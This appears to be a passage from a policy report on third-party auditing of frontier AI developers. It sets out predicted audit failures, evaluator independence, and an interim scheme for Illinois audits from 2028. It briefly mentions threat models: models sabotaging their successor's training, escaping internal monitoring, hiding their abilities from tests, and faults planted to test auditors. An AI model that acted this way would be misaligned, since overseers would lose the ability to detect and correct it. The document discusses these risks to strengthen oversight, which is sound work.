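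The harms that matter most are so rare that, as with insurance, years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the audits were good.

Frontier AI auditors would have so few clients that a second team could repeat every audit. If ten developers each had an AAL-1 audit every year, repeating all ten would cost about $3 million to $6 million a year. Larger schemes can usually afford to repeat only a sample.

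### Seven predictions

The percentages in this table are rough judgments of how likely each sign is to appear by the end of 2028, a year after Illinois audits begin.

| Failure | Earlier case | Condition that produced it | Does it hold for AI? | Sign to look for | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate mills | Unaccredited ISO 9001 certifiers | Many buyers want a cheap certificate, and few readers check it | Yes for AI-management certificates, but hardly at the frontier | Several unaccredited firms sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for less than a real audit costs | 85% |
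| Copied reports | SOC 2 firms that reused text | Auditors rely on software that drafts similar reports for many clients | Yes in the mass market | A regulator, accreditor or professional body finds nearly identical AI audit reports for different clients | 60% |
| Dependence | Gujarat's pollution auditors | The client can replace a critical auditor | Yes, mostly through control of access | An evaluator says a frontier developer reduced or ended its access after a critical finding | 50% |
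| Narrow scope | PIP's breast implants | The audit leaves out what readers assume it covers | Yes | Most public reports on frontier developers reach no conclusion about models used only inside the company | 80% |
| Unqualified auditors | Carbon-credit auditors | Nobody tests whether auditors know the subject | Yes in Illinois | At least one Illinois audit team includes nobody who has tested a frontier model | 55% |
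| Postponed deadlines | European medical devices | Audits become compulsory before there are enough auditors | Partly, because few developers need one | Illinois delays or suspends its audit duty because of a shortage of auditors | 20% |
| Late sanctions | Payment-card assessors | Inspection of auditors starts late | Yes | No auditor of a frontier developer has lost its right to audit | 90% |

The last prediction is the most likely to be right but the least informative, because there could be no sanctions by 2028 under either a good scheme or a useless one.

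Illinois is less likely to postpone the audits than the European record suggests, because two or three capable audit bodies could do all the work. Lobbying or a new federal law could still delay the audits even if there are enough auditors.

### Mills will probably avoid the frontier

Thousands of small software companies could need an AI-management certificate only to satisfy a customer's purchasing department, which is the same reason clients of ISO 9001 certificate mills need theirs.

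Frontier developers have much less reason to buy a cheap certificate. A $600,000 AAL-1 audit would cost 0.12% of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois covers. Journalists and rival researchers would also read the report and probably notice if a firm with no relevant staff had written it. A developer that wanted an easy audit would do better to hire a respectable firm and limit what the firm could examine.

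There is little direct evidence so far for the prediction about mills. No public investigation seems to have documented a mill selling ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and the leaked Delve files concerned other standards. The 85% estimate relies on how easy this market is to enter, since nobody needs permission to issue an unaccredited certificate. The prediction also requires only that several such firms exist, even if their market share is small.

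A researcher could test the prediction by asking fifty certifiers for a quote and comparing the number of auditor-days each one offers. If nearly all of them offered a plausible number by 2028, the prediction would be wrong.

### Dependence without flattery

METR's critics expected it to be too close to Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. A bank can't withdraw its examiner's legal powers. The paper also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of METR's staff.

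These are good reasons to worry, but SE Gyges wrote before METR published its November assessment, in which METR did criticise Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

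An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have ignored this. But the correction was fairly mild, and it does not show what METR would do with a finding that could stop a profitable release.

Apollo's complaint is stronger evidence that evaluators are willing to criticise developers, because Apollo made it during the pilot, when OpenAI still controlled the access Apollo needed. But the dispute also shows how much an evaluator depends on the developer, since Apollo could not make OpenAI widen access that Apollo considered too narrow.

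Some organisations depend less on their relationships with developers. In a discussion under *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood, an AI safety research group, said that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten the group's existence. Such a group can be blunt without risking its survival, but if it lost those relationships, it would also lose access to evidence that only developers can provide.

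It helps when evaluators decline payment from developers, because this removes the fee that gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to cheat. But someone still has to pay the evaluators' salaries. Ten AAL-2 audits a year would cost at least $10 million by Brundage and colleagues' estimates, and donors may not want to subsidise rich companies indefinitely. Developers will probably pay for many of the Illinois audits, so the same incentive is likely to return just as audits become compulsory.

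So far, dependence seems to affect what evaluators can see more than what they are willing to write. But that evidence is biased, because an evaluator that quietly softened its report would cause no public dispute. That is why the table gives only a 50% chance of an open case of retaliation, even though the conditions for dependence clearly exist.

### Narrow scope has already arrived

The evidence is strongest for narrow scope. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but their agreement forbids Transluce from publishing results about such models. Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release, for instance if a model sabotages the training of its successor. Transluce's published results will therefore exclude the models for which these risks may be greatest.

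Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead readers about the whole:

- An auditor examines Tarn's public model, but Tarn's engineers use another with broader permissions.
- Tarn adds a new tool or weakens a filter after the audit.
- Each component passes its own test, but the model can do harm when Tarn connects it to other software.
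- Tarn protects its public service well, but thieves can copy the model from a poorly protected training system.

The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Even with honest auditors, the system could protect Tarn more than the public if Tarn can cite a narrow audit in court or in its advertising.

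In the PIP case, surgeons had no easy way to find out how little the certifier had checked. Transluce, by contrast, has promised to report which requests OpenAI refused, and Apollo obtained the right to describe the limits of its work, so a careful reader will be able to see what these evaluators did not check. But the hospital may see only a line on Tarn's website saying that independent experts have assessed the model.

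The scope of audits could also widen. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results. If Tarn had to claim that its internal models could not escape its monitoring, an evaluator would need enough access to test that claim. The 80% in the table would be too high if several developers agreed to such evaluations and let the evaluators publish the results.

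### Are scandals over-represented?

These predictions rely on schemes that became famous for failing. Few people write about a certifier that did its job for thirty years, so the record probably makes failure look more common than it is.

The effect can be large. Suppose 20 of 100 certification schemes had a serious failure. If people documented 90% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, a researcher would find accounts of 18 failures and 8 successes. The failure rate would appear to be 69% when it was 20%.

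Some of the evidence avoids part of this problem. The Gujarat experiment included every eligible plant in two regions, and the study of New York's hiring law started from a list of employers rather than a list of complaints, so the researchers counted ordinary audits or employers along with the bad ones. But they may have chosen to study those schemes because they suspected trouble, so even these results may not be typical.

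The record also includes successes. Steamboat explosions fell after the United States adopted stricter inspections in 1852, and Gujarat's auditors became much more honest when someone other than the firms they audited chose and paid them. These cases suggest that a scheme's design affects its outcome, so failures like those in the table are not inevitable.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because a failure that nobody discovers looks like a success. PIP used its unapproved gel for more than seven years before French inspectors found out, and until then its certification appeared to be working. A weak audit of Tarn could go unnoticed for much longer.

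It is hard to say which bias is larger. The objection matters most for predictions that rely on a few notorious cases. The prediction about unqualified auditors is based mainly on inspections of two carbon-credit companies, and its probability would be higher than 55% if a random sample of auditors had shown the same faults. The prediction about narrow scope depends less on past cases, because OpenAI and Transluce have already agreed to leave internal models out of the public report.

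## An interim scheme for the years before auditors are qualified

If early audits are likely to be narrow and sometimes incompetent, that may be a reason to postpone them until the auditors are ready. Business groups in California have argued for postponement since legislators first proposed a register of AI auditors.

### The dispute over whether to start

In July 2025 Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told state senators that the register was "premature". *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (Citizen Portal, 2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing, reports that she said the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality and will breed distrust".

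The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar case in a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It said the field lacked standards for conducting audits, rules for auditors' professional conduct, and enough resources to do the work. It wanted legislators to consider other tools, such as impact assessments.

These groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, but their argument is still serious. An official register can make an unqualified auditor look qualified, and a scandal in the first year could discredit good auditors along with bad ones.

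The best reply is that waiting does not produce the missing standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the Chamber and other trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The committee's staff took this as a sign that the state needed a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

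The Chamber also opposed an early version of SB 813 unless legislators amended it. That version would have created a seven-member commission to write such standards. The Chamber argued that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, and that established standards organisations bring together thousands of experts over many years. It was probably right about the seven people, but waiting many years for a full set of standards would leave several generations of frontier models without an outside audit.

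The argument for starting before auditors are qualified is that auditors and standards improve mainly through audits. In a 2024 passage that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic wrote that nobody yet knew what a testing regime should require, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype and gather evidence about it.

The EU has already tried this with social media and other very large online platforms, which need independent audits under its Digital Services Act. Brown (2026) writes in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that the big accounting firms could handle questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had documented its systems, but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved. Criteria for that were largely missing, so each firm wrote its own from the text of the law. Brown is not a neutral source, since Brown's firm, BABL AI, certifies AI auditors and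 lobbied for the EU's approach, but Brown still admits this large weakness in it.

The audits showed where the EU needed criteria, as supporters of an early start would expect. But the criteria differed from firm to firm, and Bennett could fairly argue that this is the inconsistency the Chamber predicted.

The main objection to starting early is that if firms keep their methods secret, nobody can compare their audits. Later auditors could then learn very little from them, even while readers rely on them. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, suggested a partial answer in 2024. According to the Senate committee, it said that evaluators who lack agreed standards should "show their work" so that others can evaluate them too.

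Much of this dispute is about what an early audit claims. The case for waiting is strong if the audit certifies that Tarn's model is safe, but much weaker if it lists what the auditor checked and found. Illinois has already decided that audits will start in 2028, so the practical question is how to limit the harm that unproven auditors can do while making it easy to learn from them.

### Findings instead of a pass

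Accountants already have standard wording for modest claims. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results, allows two levels of confidence. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for example that Tarn followed its safety framework, while with limited assurance the auditor says only whether they found anything to suggest that Tarn didn't.

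Brown explains that both levels need criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The model is safe" is much too vague to qualify. The EU asked its platform auditors for reasonable assurance although few technical criteria existed to support it.

An interim audit should usually claim less than either level on technical matters. It could state what the auditor did and found, without an overall opinion:

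- "We asked for the safety-test records of all six models that Tarn released this year, and Tarn supplied five."
- "We reran 40 of Tarn's 400 cyberattack tests on its March model, and three gave a different result."

An auditor who cannot judge whether 400 tests were enough can still report these facts honestly, and another auditor with the same access can check them. The drawback is that the hospital has to work out what three different results mean, and it may not be able to. An auditor could also fill the report with easy checks, so the scheme owner should set a minimum list of procedures, including some that a developer would rather avoid.

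### Choosing the auditors

The scheme would admit auditors provisionally, for two years and for named kinds of work, as in the tiered accreditation that Brundage and colleagues propose. An auditor's approval would end automatically unless other auditors had rechecked its work and found it sound. This would prevent a weak auditor from staying approved merely because it entered early.

But a firm may hesitate to hire and train people for a two-year permit, and the full qualification may not be ready in time, as happened to the Pentagon's provisional assessors. The scheme could allow one extension of a year, with a published reason.

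Each team would need both assurance and technical staff because, as Desai argues, neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The interim scheme could require a lead from each group to sign for their own part of the report. If the leads disagreed, the report would include both views.

Suppose each audit needs two technical specialists for three months. Six audits a year would then take 36 months of specialist time, equivalent to three full-time people. But if all six developers wanted their reports in the same quarter, the audits would need 12 specialists at once, so the scheme should spread them over the year.

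Someone other than Tarn should choose the auditor, since Gujarat's pollution auditors became more honest under a system that included this change. An outside panel could name four suitable firms, let Tarn reject one for a stated reason, and draw one of the other three at random. This would be better than having Tarn submit a list of firms it liked, because it might list only lenient ones. However, Tarn may get an auditor that knows less about its systems, and it may be less open with a firm it did not choose.

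Tarn should pay the auditor through a common fund. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding in 2026 so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. Developers would still pay into the fund, but none could threaten to withhold an auditor's fee.

### Repeating part of every audit

A second team is the best protection against an auditor who did not do the work. How much of the audit it should repeat depends on the size of the market.

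Random sampling suits a mass market. Suppose certification bodies issue 2,000 AI-management certificates a year, and a second team repeats 5% of the audits, or 100. If 20 repeats reveal serious faults, the true share of faulty audits is probably between 12% and 28%, which is accurate enough to show whether the scheme has a problem.

The same rate would achieve almost nothing at the frontier. If each of the six companies in the White House accord has one audit a year, a 5% rate produces

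6 × 0.05 = 0.3 repeats a year

or about one every three years and four months. If the scheme selected each audit independently, the chance of no repeats at all in the first three years would be 0.95^18, or 40%. Any one developer would wait 20 years on average for its turn. An auditor tempted to skip some work would have little to fear.

At the frontier, a second team should therefore repeat part of every audit. Suppose an audit has 50 checks and the auditor invented the results of five. If a second team redoes ten checks chosen at random, it has a 69% chance of picking at least one of those five. If the same amount of work went into fully repeating one audit in five, the chance of catching this auditor would be at most 20%.

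Partial repeats lose this advantage if the auditor invented only one result, because the chance of picking it is 20% either way. The second team should therefore also choose a few checks itself, such as those whose results look too convenient.

By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a fifth of an AAL-1 audit would cost $60,000 to $120,000, so partial repeats of six audits would cost $360,000 to $720,000 a year. The real cost would be higher because a second team would also need time to learn Tarn's systems. For comparison, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the Government Operations Agency's estimate that running the auditor register in a 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The register would serve a much larger market, but the figures suggest that money is not the main obstacle to repeating frontier audits.

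Secrecy may be a bigger problem, because a second team would add more outsiders who could leak Tarn's secrets. Tarn would also have to keep the exact version of the model that the first team tested.

The second team could also be biased. A rival firm might exaggerate faults to win Tarn as a client, or overlook them because the firm it is checking will check its work next year. The panel should choose the second team, pay it the same whatever it finds, and bar it from becoming Tarn's main auditor for two years. A government testing institute could do some of the repeats if it had the staff.

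### Publishing disagreements and raising the requirements

The report should give its scope and main exclusions on the first page. It should also describe any disagreement between Tarn and the auditor, or between the two audit teams. Anthropic's 2026 proposal includes part of this, since evaluators would publish whether they disagree with the developer's main claims about risk and whether the redactions were appropriate.

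Disagreements are probably the most useful thing an early audit can produce. If two competent teams read the same test results and disagree about whether the tests were hard enough, the people who write the standard know what to work on next. Publishing disagreements may expose Tarn to awkward questions from customers or in court, and some would reveal a weakness to attackers. For those, the auditor could publish the subject and give the details only to the state.

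The scheme also needs dates for raising its requirements, or the modest first version could last indefinitely. One possible schedule uses the assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues:

| From | Auditor's status | Minimum technical work | What the report may claim on technical matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | No approval needed | A trial audit, partly repeated by a second team | Nothing in public, unless both sides agree |
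| 2028 | Provisional, for two years | AAL-1: typically a few weeks on one system | Procedures and findings |
| 2030 | Full, but only for work the auditor has shown it can do | AAL-2: months of work, with interviews across several departments and Tarn's unredacted safety arguments | Limited assurance on specific claims |

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, so 2030 is a cautious date. It leaves time for two rounds of repeated audits before auditors must meet the higher level. A developer that is ready earlier could go ahead.

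Fixed dates encourage audit firms to invest, but auditors may not be ready in time. When this happened with medical devices, Europe postponed the deadline. An AI scheme could instead let the audit go ahead and state any shortfall in the report, for example "This audit did not meet the 2030 requirement for interviews." Readers would then know what was missing, and the developer would have a reason to fix it.

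### An Illinois audit in 2028

Illinois law already requires some of this scheme. Tarn and its auditor could agree to much of the rest in their contract, but a few parts would need new legislation. The second column below comes from the Act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly.

| Question | What the Act already requires | What Tarn and the auditor could agree | What would need new law |
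| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the auditor? | Tarn does, and neither may have a financial interest in the other | Tarn accepts the panel's choice | Assignment by the state |
| Who does the work? | An auditor with demonstrated competence | A technical lead who works on the audit and signs for that part | A test of competence, and approval that expires |
| What may the report claim? | Whether Tarn substantially complied, and how good its internal controls are | A list of procedures and findings alongside that opinion | Limits on how Tarn advertises the result |
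| Does anyone repeat the work? | No | A second team repeats a fifth of it | Compulsory repeats |
| What does Tarn publish? | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Exclusions, disagreements and the auditor's view of the redactions | A clear right for the state to see the full report and the auditor's files |
| What if the auditor is incompetent? | The Act has no penalty for the auditor | The auditor withdraws the report and pays for a new one | Suspension or removal |

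The panel does not exist yet. Developers could fund it without appointing its members, or the state could ask a university to host it. Tarn would still sign the contract, because the Act requires the developer to retain the auditor. The contract should run for two years, and Tarn should not be able to cancel it over a critical finding.

Tarn's duty to have and follow a safety framework begins on the same day as its duty to have an audit. An auditor who arrived in January 2028 could therefore check that the framework existed, but would have no record to examine of Tarn's compliance with the Illinois duty. The audit would describe a single date, as a Type 1 SOC 2 report does.

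Waiting until December would give the auditor more evidence, but the audit would come too late to inform the Illinois Emergency Management Agency's first annual report on the Act, which is due by 1 January 2029 and can recommend changes to the law. A sensible compromise would be for the auditor to examine the period from January to June 2028, carry out the audit from July to September and deliver the report on 1 October. Tarn would have to publish it by the end of October, leaving the agency two months to use it.

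The auditor would start by checking the records to see whether Tarn ran every test it promised in its framework, whether its published summaries match the full risk assessments, and whether the person in charge of safety could actually delay a release. The Act also requires Tarn to manage the risks from models it uses internally and to send the state summaries of those risks, normally every three months. The auditor must check compliance with these duties too, so Tarn cannot exclude its internal models from the audit altogether, although it might redact most of what the auditor writes about them.

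The technical lead would then rerun some of Tarn's tests on one model. The contract should require this, because the Act does not clearly do so. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the checks in September, while Tarn still had the same version of the model.

The Act requires Tarn to describe what kind of information it has redacted and to justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It does not require the auditor to judge whether the justifications are sound. Under the interim scheme, the auditor would add a sentence on whether they are, and the first page might say, "We did not assess whether Tarn's tests would detect a model that was hiding its abilities."

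The Act requires the auditor's report to include any recommendations for improving Tarn's compliance, which could weaken the auditor's independence over time. If Tarn adopts them, the same auditor will judge its own advice in 2029. Desai warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls it reviews. The second team could examine those controls, so Tarn would not have to change auditors every year.

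Suppose the second team discovers that the auditor never opened some of the records it claimed to have read. The Act's fines apply only to developers. The attorney general might argue that an audit by an incompetent firm does not count, and that Tarn therefore broke the law by failing to get a proper one. That would encourage Tarn to choose carefully, but it would not stop the auditor from selling the same work to another developer.

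A contract can require the auditor to withdraw the report, inform its other clients and pay for a replacement, but it cannot remove the auditor from the market. A public body should decide whether to do that. If developers agreed among themselves not to hire the firm, they could use the same agreement to punish a strict auditor, and it might break competition law.

Illinois has no such body. California will be able to remove auditors from its register, but it does not have to open the register until January 2029. According to the Assembly committee, the draft Great American AI Act would let a federal centre suspend auditors or revoke their licences, but it is not law. In 2028, an incompetent auditor of a frontier developer could therefore lose its clients but probably not its right to work.

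Illinois could fill part of this gap without a new source of money, because the Act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it. An amendment could include the panel and the second team in that cost and give the agency power to bar an auditor after a hearing.

The companies in the White House accord could try out the scheme's voluntary parts in 2027. The accord would allow this because it lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight, which Wheeler (2026) criticizes in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*.

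### How the interim scheme could fail

Provisional status could become permanent. For example, the scheme might have five provisional auditors in 2030, only two of which have passed their reviews. Expelling the other three would leave developers short of auditors, so the scheme owner would be tempted to extend those firms' approval again. Approving firms for specific kinds of work reduces this pressure, because a firm that failed its review for evaluating dangerous capabilities could still check records. Even so, the scheme owner will find it hard to reject any firm while the scheme depends on only a handful.

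The audits could also falsely reassure people. When California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". An interim audit could have the same effect even if every sentence in it were true, because Tarn might reduce a careful 60-page report to the words "independently audited" on its website. The contract could require Tarn to use a standard sentence instead, such as "An auditor with provisional approval checked 50 items and did not assess whether the model is safe." But a competitor that had not signed such a contract could advertise more freely, so the scheme would eventually need a law on advertising.

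The last risk is that the first audit firms write rules that shut out their rivals. They will have the most experience, so the people drafting the standard will consult them. A requirement that auditors have five years of experience auditing AI, for instance, would sound prudent but exclude every newcomer.

For the commission in the early version of California's SB 813, the Assembly committee proposed a practising accountant with experience of AI assurance in place of the head of the state's accountancy board. The accountant would probably know more about the work but might belong to a firm that sells it. The final law has no commission, so the state agency will face the same choice when it sets up its working groups.

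Brown's advice to build on ISAE 3000 involves a similar trade-off. Adopting it would save years of work on independence, evidence and reporting. But the standard comes with firm-wide quality-management rules, which a large accounting firm already follows and a laboratory with ten researchers may not.

The best protection is to let new firms qualify through their results. A new firm could join the second team, repeat parts of several audits, and gain approval if its findings held up. Firms that sell audits should advise on the rules but not hold most of the votes. Anthropic's proposal to fund new evaluators would help, although a developer has an interest in who audits it. Desai warns that a process too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market, so the full scheme should apply only to the frontier.

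### When the interim period should end

The interim period should end separately for each kind of work, because auditors will probably learn to check records well before they can judge tests for dangerous capabilities. Four conditions seem reasonable:

- For two years in a row, the second team agrees with the first on at least 90% of the checks it repeats. With six audits a year and ten repeated checks in each, that means 108 out of 120.
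- Auditors find at least eight out of ten faults that someone has planted for them.
- At least four firms that do not share owners or staff have full approval for that kind of work, so the scheme can expel one.
- A public body can open auditors' files and suspend them, and has inspected every firm at least once.

The planted faults are necessary because two teams can agree and both be wrong. Tarn's engineers could delete some test results from a log, or train a copy of a model to misbehave in a way the auditors don't know about. An auditor who typically finds half of such faults would have only about a 5% chance of passing the eight-out-of-ten test. However, planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so passing would show only that an auditor can find the kinds of fault engineers thought to plant.

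The exact numbers are debatable, but the scheme owner should publish them before the first audit. Otherwise, in 2030, auditors who want full approval and developers who want a more impressive certificate will both have a reason to say the conditions have been met. If auditors still cannot meet the conditions for dangerous capabilities by then, their reports on that subject should continue to list findings without an opinion, even if they have full approval for everything else.
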